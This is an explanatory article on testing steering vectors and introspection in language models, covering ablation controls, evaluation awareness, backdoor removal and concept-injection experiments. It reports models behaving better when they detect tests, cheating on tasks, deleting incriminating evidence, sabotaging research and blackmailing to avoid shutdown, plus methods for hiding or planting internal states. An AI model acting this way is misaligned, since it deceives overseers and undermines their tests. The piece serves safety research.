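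Any ablation or patch also needs a comparison with random components or directions of the same size. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) shows why the sizes should match. Its method divides a model's activations into groups of directions, called subspaces, without specifying in advance what each should represent. Huang and Hahn patched each subspace of GPT-2 Small in turn and scored how concentrated the effect was in a few of them, from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 for a single subspace. Their subspaces averaged 0.71 over five tests, and random ones of the same sizes averaged 0.21.

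Patching a subspace in which activations vary a lot is a bigger intervention, so they also divided each effect by that variance. In one test, this lowered their method's score from 0.63 to 0.38, below the 0.51 for subspaces based on the directions of greatest variation. Without the adjustment, their method would have looked better than this simple alternative.

For claims about a direction, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries all information passing from earlier to later layers at a given token. They also advise repeating the patch with the direction's disconnected part removed, and identifying which earlier components write to the direction. The direction should also work on examples not used in the search, as Wu and colleagues insist.

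The researcher can also test the head by copying its output from the question about Varrand into a question about an author from Turku. If the model then answers "Kotka", and does the equivalent for many other pairs of authors, general damage is an unlikely explanation, because damage alone would not reliably produce the town that matches the copied output.

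## Did steering change the internal state it was aimed at?

Ablation removes something from an activation h, while steering adds a scaled vector v to it, giving h + αv. A negative α pushes the model away from what v represents. Researchers usually add the vector at every token, in one or several layers. To build v from contrasting texts, they often average the difference in activations over many pairs that differ in one respect.

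Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes one vector made from a single pair of texts. One text described the assistant as an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as an AI talking with a user. Subtracting the vector should make the model less likely to treat its situation as a test.

Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large set of vectors called features, only a few of which are active on any one text. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of individual neurons steer about as well as trained methods.

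### What a changed answer can prove

Suppose a researcher subtracts the "testing" vector and the model stops saying that it is in a test. The researcher might claim only that the vector was subtracted, or that the behaviour changed. The strongest claim is that the behaviour changed because the model no longer internally represents the situation as a test.

A probe can seem to confirm the strongest claim when it confirms only that the vector was added. If the probe measures the activation along v, its reading after steering is

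v · (h + αv) = v · h + α(v · v).

The reading shifts by the same amount on every text, whatever v means to the model.

Steering also removes no information at the layer where it first acts. Let h_T be the activation on a test and h_R the activation on a real conversation. After the researcher subtracts αv from both, the difference between them is

(h_T − αv) − (h_R − αv) = h_T − h_R.

Steering has moved both activations, but a newly trained linear probe could tell them apart as well as before. Ablating the direction v would at least have removed their difference along v. If steering makes the model lose the distinction, the loss must happen in later layers, which respond nonlinearly to the shifted activations.

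### Strength, random vectors and side effects

A weak vector has no visible effect, and a very strong one makes the model write gibberish. If the behaviour changes gradually with α while the answers stay coherent, that supports the claim that v represents the intended state. If the behaviour changes only when α is almost large enough to make the text incoherent, damage to the model is the more likely cause.

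A result at one steering strength may not hold at another. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show how often a vector made from contrasting texts would. He answers this objection by arguing that nobody has defined a "natural" direction in a way that would rule his out.

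Steering, like ablation, needs a control that uses random vectors, here of the same length as the steering vector, but this control can be too weak. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with any given direction. It therefore contains very little of any particular feature, and the model may barely respond to it. Random features from a sparse autoencoder are a stricter control because they are closer to directions the model uses.

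The researcher also has to check for general damage, as with ablation. For example, a vector aimed at evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is in a test) should not affect how well the model does arithmetic. These tests should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions, because a model may still pick the right letter when its prose has become incoherent.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

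A steering vector can shift answers in the intended direction on average and still shift many individual answers the opposite way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured the effect on each example in 40 datasets. How much the effect varied within a dataset depended partly on the dataset, since this variation had a correlation of 0.465 between Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B.

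*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors made with several types of prompt, using 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. Every type raised the average preference for the intended answer, but 29 to 43 per cent of examples moved in the opposite direction. On the six datasets hardest to steer, about half did.

An average can hide examples that moved in the wrong direction. If 65 per cent of examples move by 1 point in the intended direction and 35 per cent move by half a point in the opposite direction, the average is still a gain of 0.475 points.

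Steering worked better on datasets where the differences between positive and negative texts pointed in similar directions. When the directions vary widely, the average difference represents none of them well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a follow-up on 36 datasets, found that on the more steerable ones, a vector built from a few examples was close to the one built from 500. A researcher can therefore build v separately from each half of the data and compare the two vectors before steering. Even if they are similar, v may not represent the intended state, because all the pairs may share some other difference, such as the word "testing".

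### Backdoors in 16 models

Steering could be a practical way to make an untrusted model safer. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed the direction behind their refusals. That person could also have added a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

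Harabor and colleagues took their first steering direction from a probe. They built it from the six questions in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, an earlier Anthropic post that used such probes to detect models with hidden behaviours. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

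A direction built from the trigger itself worked better. Researchers who planted the backdoor can build one, but someone who downloads a suspicious model does not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A tester who relied on such a benchmark could report that steering had turned off the backdoor and left the model intact, when it had made the model too incoherent to carry out the backdoored behaviour.

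A vector can turn on a backdoor without revealing its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained vectors that made models perform the backdoored action on prompts without the trigger, then compared the vectors with known features to identify the trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. A vector that produces the action may act on a late step, after the model would normally have recognised the trigger.

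### Predicting which features will steer

Researchers usually infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary notes from Anthropic, show that two features can look alike by these measures and have different effects. Both features in their example respond to the colour green and raise the scores of green-related words. When the model has to name the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changes nothing.

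The two features have different effects because they influence different later features. The one that changes the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the question asks for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature does change the answer, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

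They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to do so. The score is

(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1),

so 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
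|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Ranking by the usual descriptions was barely better than random, and using the connections helped moderately. Ten groups is a small sample, but the result is a reason to be cautious about negative findings. If steering with a "green" feature has no effect, the model may still be using the concept through another feature.

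The same problem affects safety audits. Goel and colleagues tested several "desperation" features on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature led the model to blackmail, and it was the only one whose connections to other features suggested acting out of desperation. The others connected to features for discussing desperation.

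### Recovery partway through an answer

Steering can stop controlling a model's answer while researchers are still adding the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them towards unrelated features. They set the steering strength for each feature so that the models' first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

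In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities and steered it towards a feature for body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and explained probability. The judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted like this in 7.4 per cent of its answers, and restarting improved 3.8 per cent of all its answers. In the four smaller models, restarting improved fewer than 1 per cent of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The count includes only recoveries that the model announced, so it excludes any gradual return to the subject.

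Reading its own off-topic text was enough to make the model start again, so these restarts need not mean that it had sensed the vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering, it restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 per cent with steering. About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

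The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 cases of successful recovery, the researchers compared how well the model stayed on the subject under continued steering. The steered answer scored 8.7 with no on-topic text before it and 30.4 after a passage of on-topic text written without steering. The text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. But they chose these cases because the correction had worked, and that selection may have raised the last score even if the model has no special resistance to steering.

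McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 features associated with self-correction. Setting them to zero reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, while ablating random features did not reduce successful recoveries. Telling the model to get back on track if it went off-topic raised restarts to 31.7 per cent. How long steering lasts can therefore depend on the prompt, so testers should score the whole answer and not only its opening.

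### When a model stops saying that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is an especially difficult target for steering because its most visible sign is text in the model's output about being tested. Steering might suppress that text without removing the model's internal representation of being in a test. The model could then keep behaving well because it detects a test, and its developers would wrongly conclude that it behaves well everywhere.

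For the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic suppressed 14 vectors one at a time. Ten were features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from contrasting texts. The test scenarios tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself.

| Test | Mentioned testing, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective vectors | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
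|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the temptation scenarios, all 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. This is weak evidence about its internal state, because ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones also reduced these mentions, though by less. The misaligned actions are better evidence, since none of the random features produced any. In the sabotage test, the increase was one or a few cases out of 50. A result of zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6 per cent, so the increase could be due to chance.

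The random features are a fair comparison only for the ten chosen features. Anthropic did not adjust the four contrast vectors to the same length, so they may have pushed the model harder. The researchers also set the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without serious degradation, and they acknowledge in the card that a more systematic method is needed.

In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the deliberation that usually precedes such behaviour. The card suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without thinking about ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning. Anthropic thinks it less likely that the vectors mixed evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, because neither the contrasting texts nor the features seem to concern good or bad conduct.

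A separate analysis used no steering, which avoided the problem of damage. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model. Among the answers that did not mention testing, the activity of four of the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. Together with the steering results, this evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. It does not show that the model stopped representing the test when the researchers suppressed a vector.

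### Models trained to reveal what they recognise

Researchers can train a model to show that it recognises a test without saying so. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Python type hints (optional labels for the kinds of values in a program) during tests but not in real use. They also used invented documents to teach it that a particular cue always means a test. Steering made the model write code as it would in real use, even when the cue was present.

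They built the vector from the original model, before it learned to write type hints in tests, so the vector cannot simply have encoded that habit. But it could still have acted somewhere between the model recognising the test and writing the hints, without changing the recognition.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, extended the idea beyond programming. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They then compared two ways of changing how often the symbol appeared, a statement in the prompt and a vector that Hua and colleagues had made by contrasting evaluation with real use. The table shows the results.

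| Questions | No statement | Told "evaluation" | Told "deployment" | Told "not an evaluation" | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
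| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

On all 14 datasets that Donnelly and colleagues compared, steering the model towards deployment had more effect than telling it that it was deployed, yet they conclude that prompts work better than steering. The researchers may also have steered towards the wrong state. A deployed model can still receive an exam question, so the vector may have made the model "believe" that it was deployed while leaving its recognition of exam questions largely untouched.

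The vector that steered best was poor at predicting whether the symbol would appear. Donnelly and colleagues tested it on the model's activations just before reasoning began. On three of four datasets, it had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.93 on the fourth, BBH, but there the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol even better. Other probes did better than the vector, though none was reliable on all four datasets. Success at steering therefore can't replace a separate test of what a vector represents. The result doesn't prove that this vector is unrelated to recognition, because the model may not yet have recognised the test before it began reasoning.

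*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) includes a test of this kind. It computes v · h at each token of texts from an unfamiliar dataset, averages the results, and checks whether the average separates the two kinds of text. However, its plot by layer shows |AUROC − 0.5|, which is the same whether a vector ranks the two kinds of text correctly or consistently in reverse. Steering with a reversed vector would push the model in the wrong direction.

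Training a model to reveal when it recognises a test also has a limit. The § symbol tended to appear where the original model would have remarked on exam-like questions (a correlation of 0.42), but its correlation with remarks that someone intended to test the model's behaviour was slightly negative (−0.09). The second kind of recognition matters most for safety tests, so these results may not carry over to them.

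### Evaluation awareness in newer Claude models

Newer models can recognise tests without saying so even when nobody steers them. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute that compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. The share in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so counting only spontaneous remarks would have suggested that evaluation awareness was declining.

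In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The model also mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models, but the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge model scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the scoring threshold, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A count of affected transcripts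 can't measure that, because it doesn't show what the model would have done without the awareness.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model its task is part of a benchmark can now have a large effect on its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt added that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

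This kind of comparison would show what cheating rate to expect if steering worked. A researcher could keep the added sentence in the prompt and suppress evaluation awareness in the activations. If steering cancelled the effect of the sentence, Fable 5.2 should cheat about 34 per cent of the time. A rate near 7 per cent would mean that the sentence still had its effect, even if the model no longer mentioned the test. A rate of 60 per cent would suggest that the vector had weakened the model's restraint more generally, or had also suppressed suspicions of being tested that came from the task itself.

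## Can a model report that its own activations were altered?

Researchers who add a vector to a model's activations can also ask the model whether it notices anything. If the answers were reliable, this would be a quick check that needs no probe or retraining. But a steered model can often infer from its own odd text that something is wrong, as Llama-3.3-70B may have done when it restarted its answers, so a fair test has to rule out this explanation.

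### Concept injection

The standard test is concept injection, which Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried on several Claude models. It has four steps:

1. Make a vector for a concept such as bread. Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activation just before the answer began, and subtracted the average activation for other words. He did this for 50 randomly chosen words.
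2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and that they do so on only some trials. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. On the injection trials, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.
4. Have a second model grade the answer. It counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept, and then names the right one. Otherwise the model could simply have noticed that it was writing about bread.

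Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected concepts in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned them without recognising an injection. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and much stronger injections made the answers incoherent. The model did better with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" than with other kinds of words.

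The result also depends on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept.

### Causal bypassing

A correct report need not come from the state it describes. After a researcher subtracts the "testing" vector, for instance, a model may deny that it is in a test only because the vector has made words about testing less likely. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call this causal bypassing. They want to establish the first of these two routes and exclude the second:

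intervention → internal state → report

intervention → report

Naming the injected concept is weak evidence for the first route, because steering a model towards bread makes it talk about bread anyway. Morris and Plunkett give more weight to the "yes" the model gives before it names the concept. A bread vector is unrelated to the idea of being injected, so it is hard to see how it could directly produce that "yes".

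A reader of their post suggested that the vector may incline the model to bring up bread, and that saying "yes, I detect a thought" is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model could then bring up bread after saying "no", but it still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues (2026) tested two open models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. One of their prompts rewarded detection and penalised any mention of a concept, and the models still detected some injections without false alarms. An urge to mention the concept therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

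### A general lean towards "yes"

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with "no", and injection did not produce more "yes" answers.

Small models can fail this check completely. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) measured how much an injection raised the score of "Yes" relative to "No" in Llama-3.1-8B, both for a question about injected thoughts and for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and were almost the same size. Their difference averaged −0.006, with a spread of 0.033. In this model, answering "Yes" to the question about injected thoughts therefore gives no information about the injection beyond the general shift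 toward "Yes".

Injection can also bias a model toward "yes" only on questions that resemble the real one, which is whether it detects an injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found little general bias in Qwen3-235B when they asked plain factual questions under injection. But at one layer and strength, the model said it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At the other layers, it answered "yes" more often to the real question than to any of these controls. The excess over such controls is a better measure of detection than the raw rate of "yes" answers.

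Hahami and colleagues inject a vector into one of five sentences and ask the model which one it was, so a bias towards answering "yes" cannot help. At the best layer and strength, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model chose correctly about 65 per cent of the time and an 8-billion-parameter one about 88 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A model can therefore hold usable information about an injection even when a "yes" from it is uninformative. Accuracy depends heavily on the settings, though. With ten sentences, and averaged over all layers and strengths, the larger model was right only 16.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

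### Detecting a change without naming it

Lindsey's measure requires a model both to detect that a concept was injected and to name it correctly. Lederman and Mahowald measured detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. The table shows the range of their results across layers, averaged over injection strengths and excluding incoherent answers.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
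|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

Two further experiments suggest that detection and naming are separate. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to have said the injected word earlier in the conversation. At one layer of Qwen, this raised correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. In the second, they stopped adding the vector before the answer began, and correct naming dropped sharply. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what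 it was, and that the vector steers some guesses to the right word.

If that is correct, a model's "yes" shows at most that something changed. It cannot confirm that a steering vector altered the intended state, because a badly made vector could produce the same answer.

### An injection in an earlier turn

In the experiments with Claude, the vector was still active while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed it before questioning the model. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a conversation with a scripted first exchange, and added a concept vector only while the model processed that exchange. They then asked about an injection. The text was the same on every trial, so the only trace of the injection was in the activations the model had stored from the first exchange.

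The probability of "yes" in response to a plain question was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens to read the model's intermediate layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, before the last few layers reduced it. A tester who read only the ordinary answers would have concluded that the model had detected nothing.

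The controls are good but leave some doubt. Injection hardly changed the answers to clear factual questions, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection raised "yes" answers by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, the answers to these questions shifted more than the answers to the question about injection. Some of the effect may therefore come from injection pushing uncertain answers toward "yes", whatever the question.

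The prompt's effect is also hard to explain as better understanding. A vague question preceded by meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy, 84 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the Qwen model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, it almost always identified "programming" and usually "death" and "truth", but never "cats" or "bread". They see this as evidence that the model detects more than just the presence of an alteration. Lederman and Mahowald object that the stored activations may simply make the model more likely to pick one item on the list, which would again be causal bypassing.

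### A mechanism in Gemma

Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma3-27B that produce the "yes" answer. They used transcoders, networks that break an MLP block's computation into features much as a sparse autoencoder does with activations. Across 500 concept vectors injected at layer 37 of 62, the model reported an injection in about 39 per cent of trials.

Macar and colleagues give the name "gates" to some features in the later layers that promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of other features just after the injection layer, which they call "evidence carriers", become more active as an injection in their preferred direction grows stronger. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

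The researchers tested the role of the gates with two interventions. When they injected a concept but held the leading gates at their normal values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they injected nothing but set the gates to the values they have during an injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1 per cent of trials. The gates therefore help cause the model's answer. The second result also shows that someone with access to the activations can make a model report an injected thought when there is none.

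Macar and colleagues also tested whether a single direction that favours answering "yes" could explain detection. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, they injected the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both injections led to detection. A single "yes" direction could not explain these cases, because reversing an injection that favoured "yes" would favour "no".

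Gemma did not have this ability before it was trained as an assistant. The original model reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3 per cent of the time) as when there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, ordinary training on example answers did not produce the ability. It first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

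Assistant training may also hide some of the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent at a lower injection strength, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. They also trained a single vector that, when added on every trial, raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. They interpret this as evidence that the model had an ability it wasn't using. But they trained the vector on correct answers to the same question, so the vector may have added some of the ability.

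### Is it only a general alarm?

A model could detect injections just by noticing unusual activations, even if it can't tell an injection from a strange prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) by adding a third kind of trial. They left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

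Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B did well on the usual test, with few false alarms, but they also often reported an injected thought after the prompt about an obsession. When Singh and colleagues added an answer option for a change made through the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the usual test cannot establish introspection, but not that models lack it. A simple rule that flags activation vectors that are too long would also detect many injections.

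Other experiments show models confusing the source of a change. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' tests with the explanatory document, the model was 70 per cent accurate when the prompt correctly said that someone might have changed its activations, and 84 per cent accurate when the prompt wrongly said that someone might have retrained its weights.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into a model that also receives images. The model correctly reported an injected thought in 34.7 per cent of trials with a plain grey image, and less often with a real photograph. The researchers then replaced the photograph's activations with those of the grey image from a chosen layer onwards. Replacing them from layer 5 or 15 restored the reports, but replacing them from layer 25 or later left correct reports at 0.7 to 2.7 per cent. In 69 to 77 per cent of those later-layer trials, the model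 said that it could see the injected concept in the picture, so the injection had clearly affected the model even though it misattributed the concept to the image.

Lindsey deliberately induced a false report. He showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked about the answer afterwards, Claude usually called it an accident. When he also added the "bread" vector to the activations from before the answer, Claude more often said it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. Claude evidently used its earlier activations to judge what it had intended, so the judgement was easy to manipulate.

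The evidence suggests that some larger models detect altered activations through an internal signal. Models can locate an altered sentence, which a bias towards answering "yes" cannot explain. Qwen also detected a vector after it had been removed, which it could not have done just by reading its own text. But nobody has shown that the signal is specific to injections, or that the model represents the fact that its own state has changed. Lindsey lists such a representation as one of four requirements for introspection, along with accuracy, causal dependence on the state, and independence from the model's own output. He acknowledges that he did not demonstrate it directly.

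Testers need to know what errors the mechanism causes more than how it works. A mechanism that responds to anything unusual is useful if the prompts are ordinary and the intervention is the only unusual event. It is much less useful in a safety test full of strange scenarios, which could also trigger it.

### When the model reports nothing

A model can report that nothing changed even when its activations and behaviour clearly show a change. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them about it. None did better than chance. The largest comparison used 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs from two models, and the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe detected the alteration with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one of these two models and 75.0 per cent in the other.

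The result conflicts with Lindsey's less than it seems to, because Ferrara's alterations did not represent known concepts. Lindsey also found that random vectors had to be much larger before Claude detected them, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. The form of the question also matters. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but it reported lower confidence on altered runs, which distinguished them from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

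In a later experiment, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a vector that earlier researchers had linked to pain while Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models carried out neutral tasks. The models then chose which intervention they had received: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or none. As a control, Ferrara removed the vector and showed each model its own altered answer, to test what it could infer from the text alone.

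Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain vector. The smaller models named it no more often than their altered text would explain. The vector still had an effect. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain vector, compared with 16 to 29 per cent with a sadness vector. A probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy at the point where the report began.

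The models may have failed to name pain partly because the vector represents something else in them. With the vector applied, one model's completions of "I feel" often contained words such as "guilty" and "stupid", and none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. But a mislabeled vector cannot explain why the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B said that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports.

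### Training a model to detect injections

Training can make the reports far more sensitive. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1 per cent of injections. Afterwards the results varied widely:

| Model | Detected the injection | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|
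| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the models gave a false alarm in the main test, which included 125 trials without an injection. In a separate experiment that varied the injection's position in the prompt, Gemma's false alarm rate was 4 to 6 per cent.

The trained detector recognises only vectors similar to those in its training. Rivera and Africa made the training vectors by averaging differences in activations, as Lindsey did. Detection of vectors made in other ways depended on their cosine similarity to vectors of this kind. Those with a similarity above 0.6 were detected at least 64 per cent of the time. Vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, had a similarity of 0.287 and were detected 1 per cent of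 the time.

This blindness is partly deliberate, because an eighth of the training examples contained random noise of the same size as a concept vector and were labelled as having no injection. The trained Gemma model answered that there was no injection for 94 per cent of such noise. That is sensible for a concept detector, but a tester who wants to know whether anyone has altered the activations would count each of those answers as a miss.

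Training the models to report interventions also changed them in other ways, so a tester who does this is no longer testing quite the same model. Gemma's score on MMLU fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1 per cent before training. The trained models were also easier to steer towards wrong answers, so detecting a vector did not help them resist it.

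Hahami and colleagues trained models to pick the altered sentence out of ten, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama improved from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent. On a new task, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, its average accuracy rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, and it reached 100 per cent at its best setting. They report this as evidence that the skill carried over, but guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so average accuracy rose only from below chance to about chance.

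### What a "yes" or a "no" is worth

The value of a report depends on two rates. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of injections that the model reports, and f the share of unaltered runs on which it gives a false alarm. If an injection is as likely as not before the model answers, then

P(injection | "yes") = s / (s + f)

P(injection | "no") = (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + (1 − f)).

If a model never gives false alarms, every "yes" is correct. But seeing no false alarms in 100 trials rules out only rates above about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and seeing none in 125 trials rules out only rates above about 2.4 per cent. The table shows the difference this makes.

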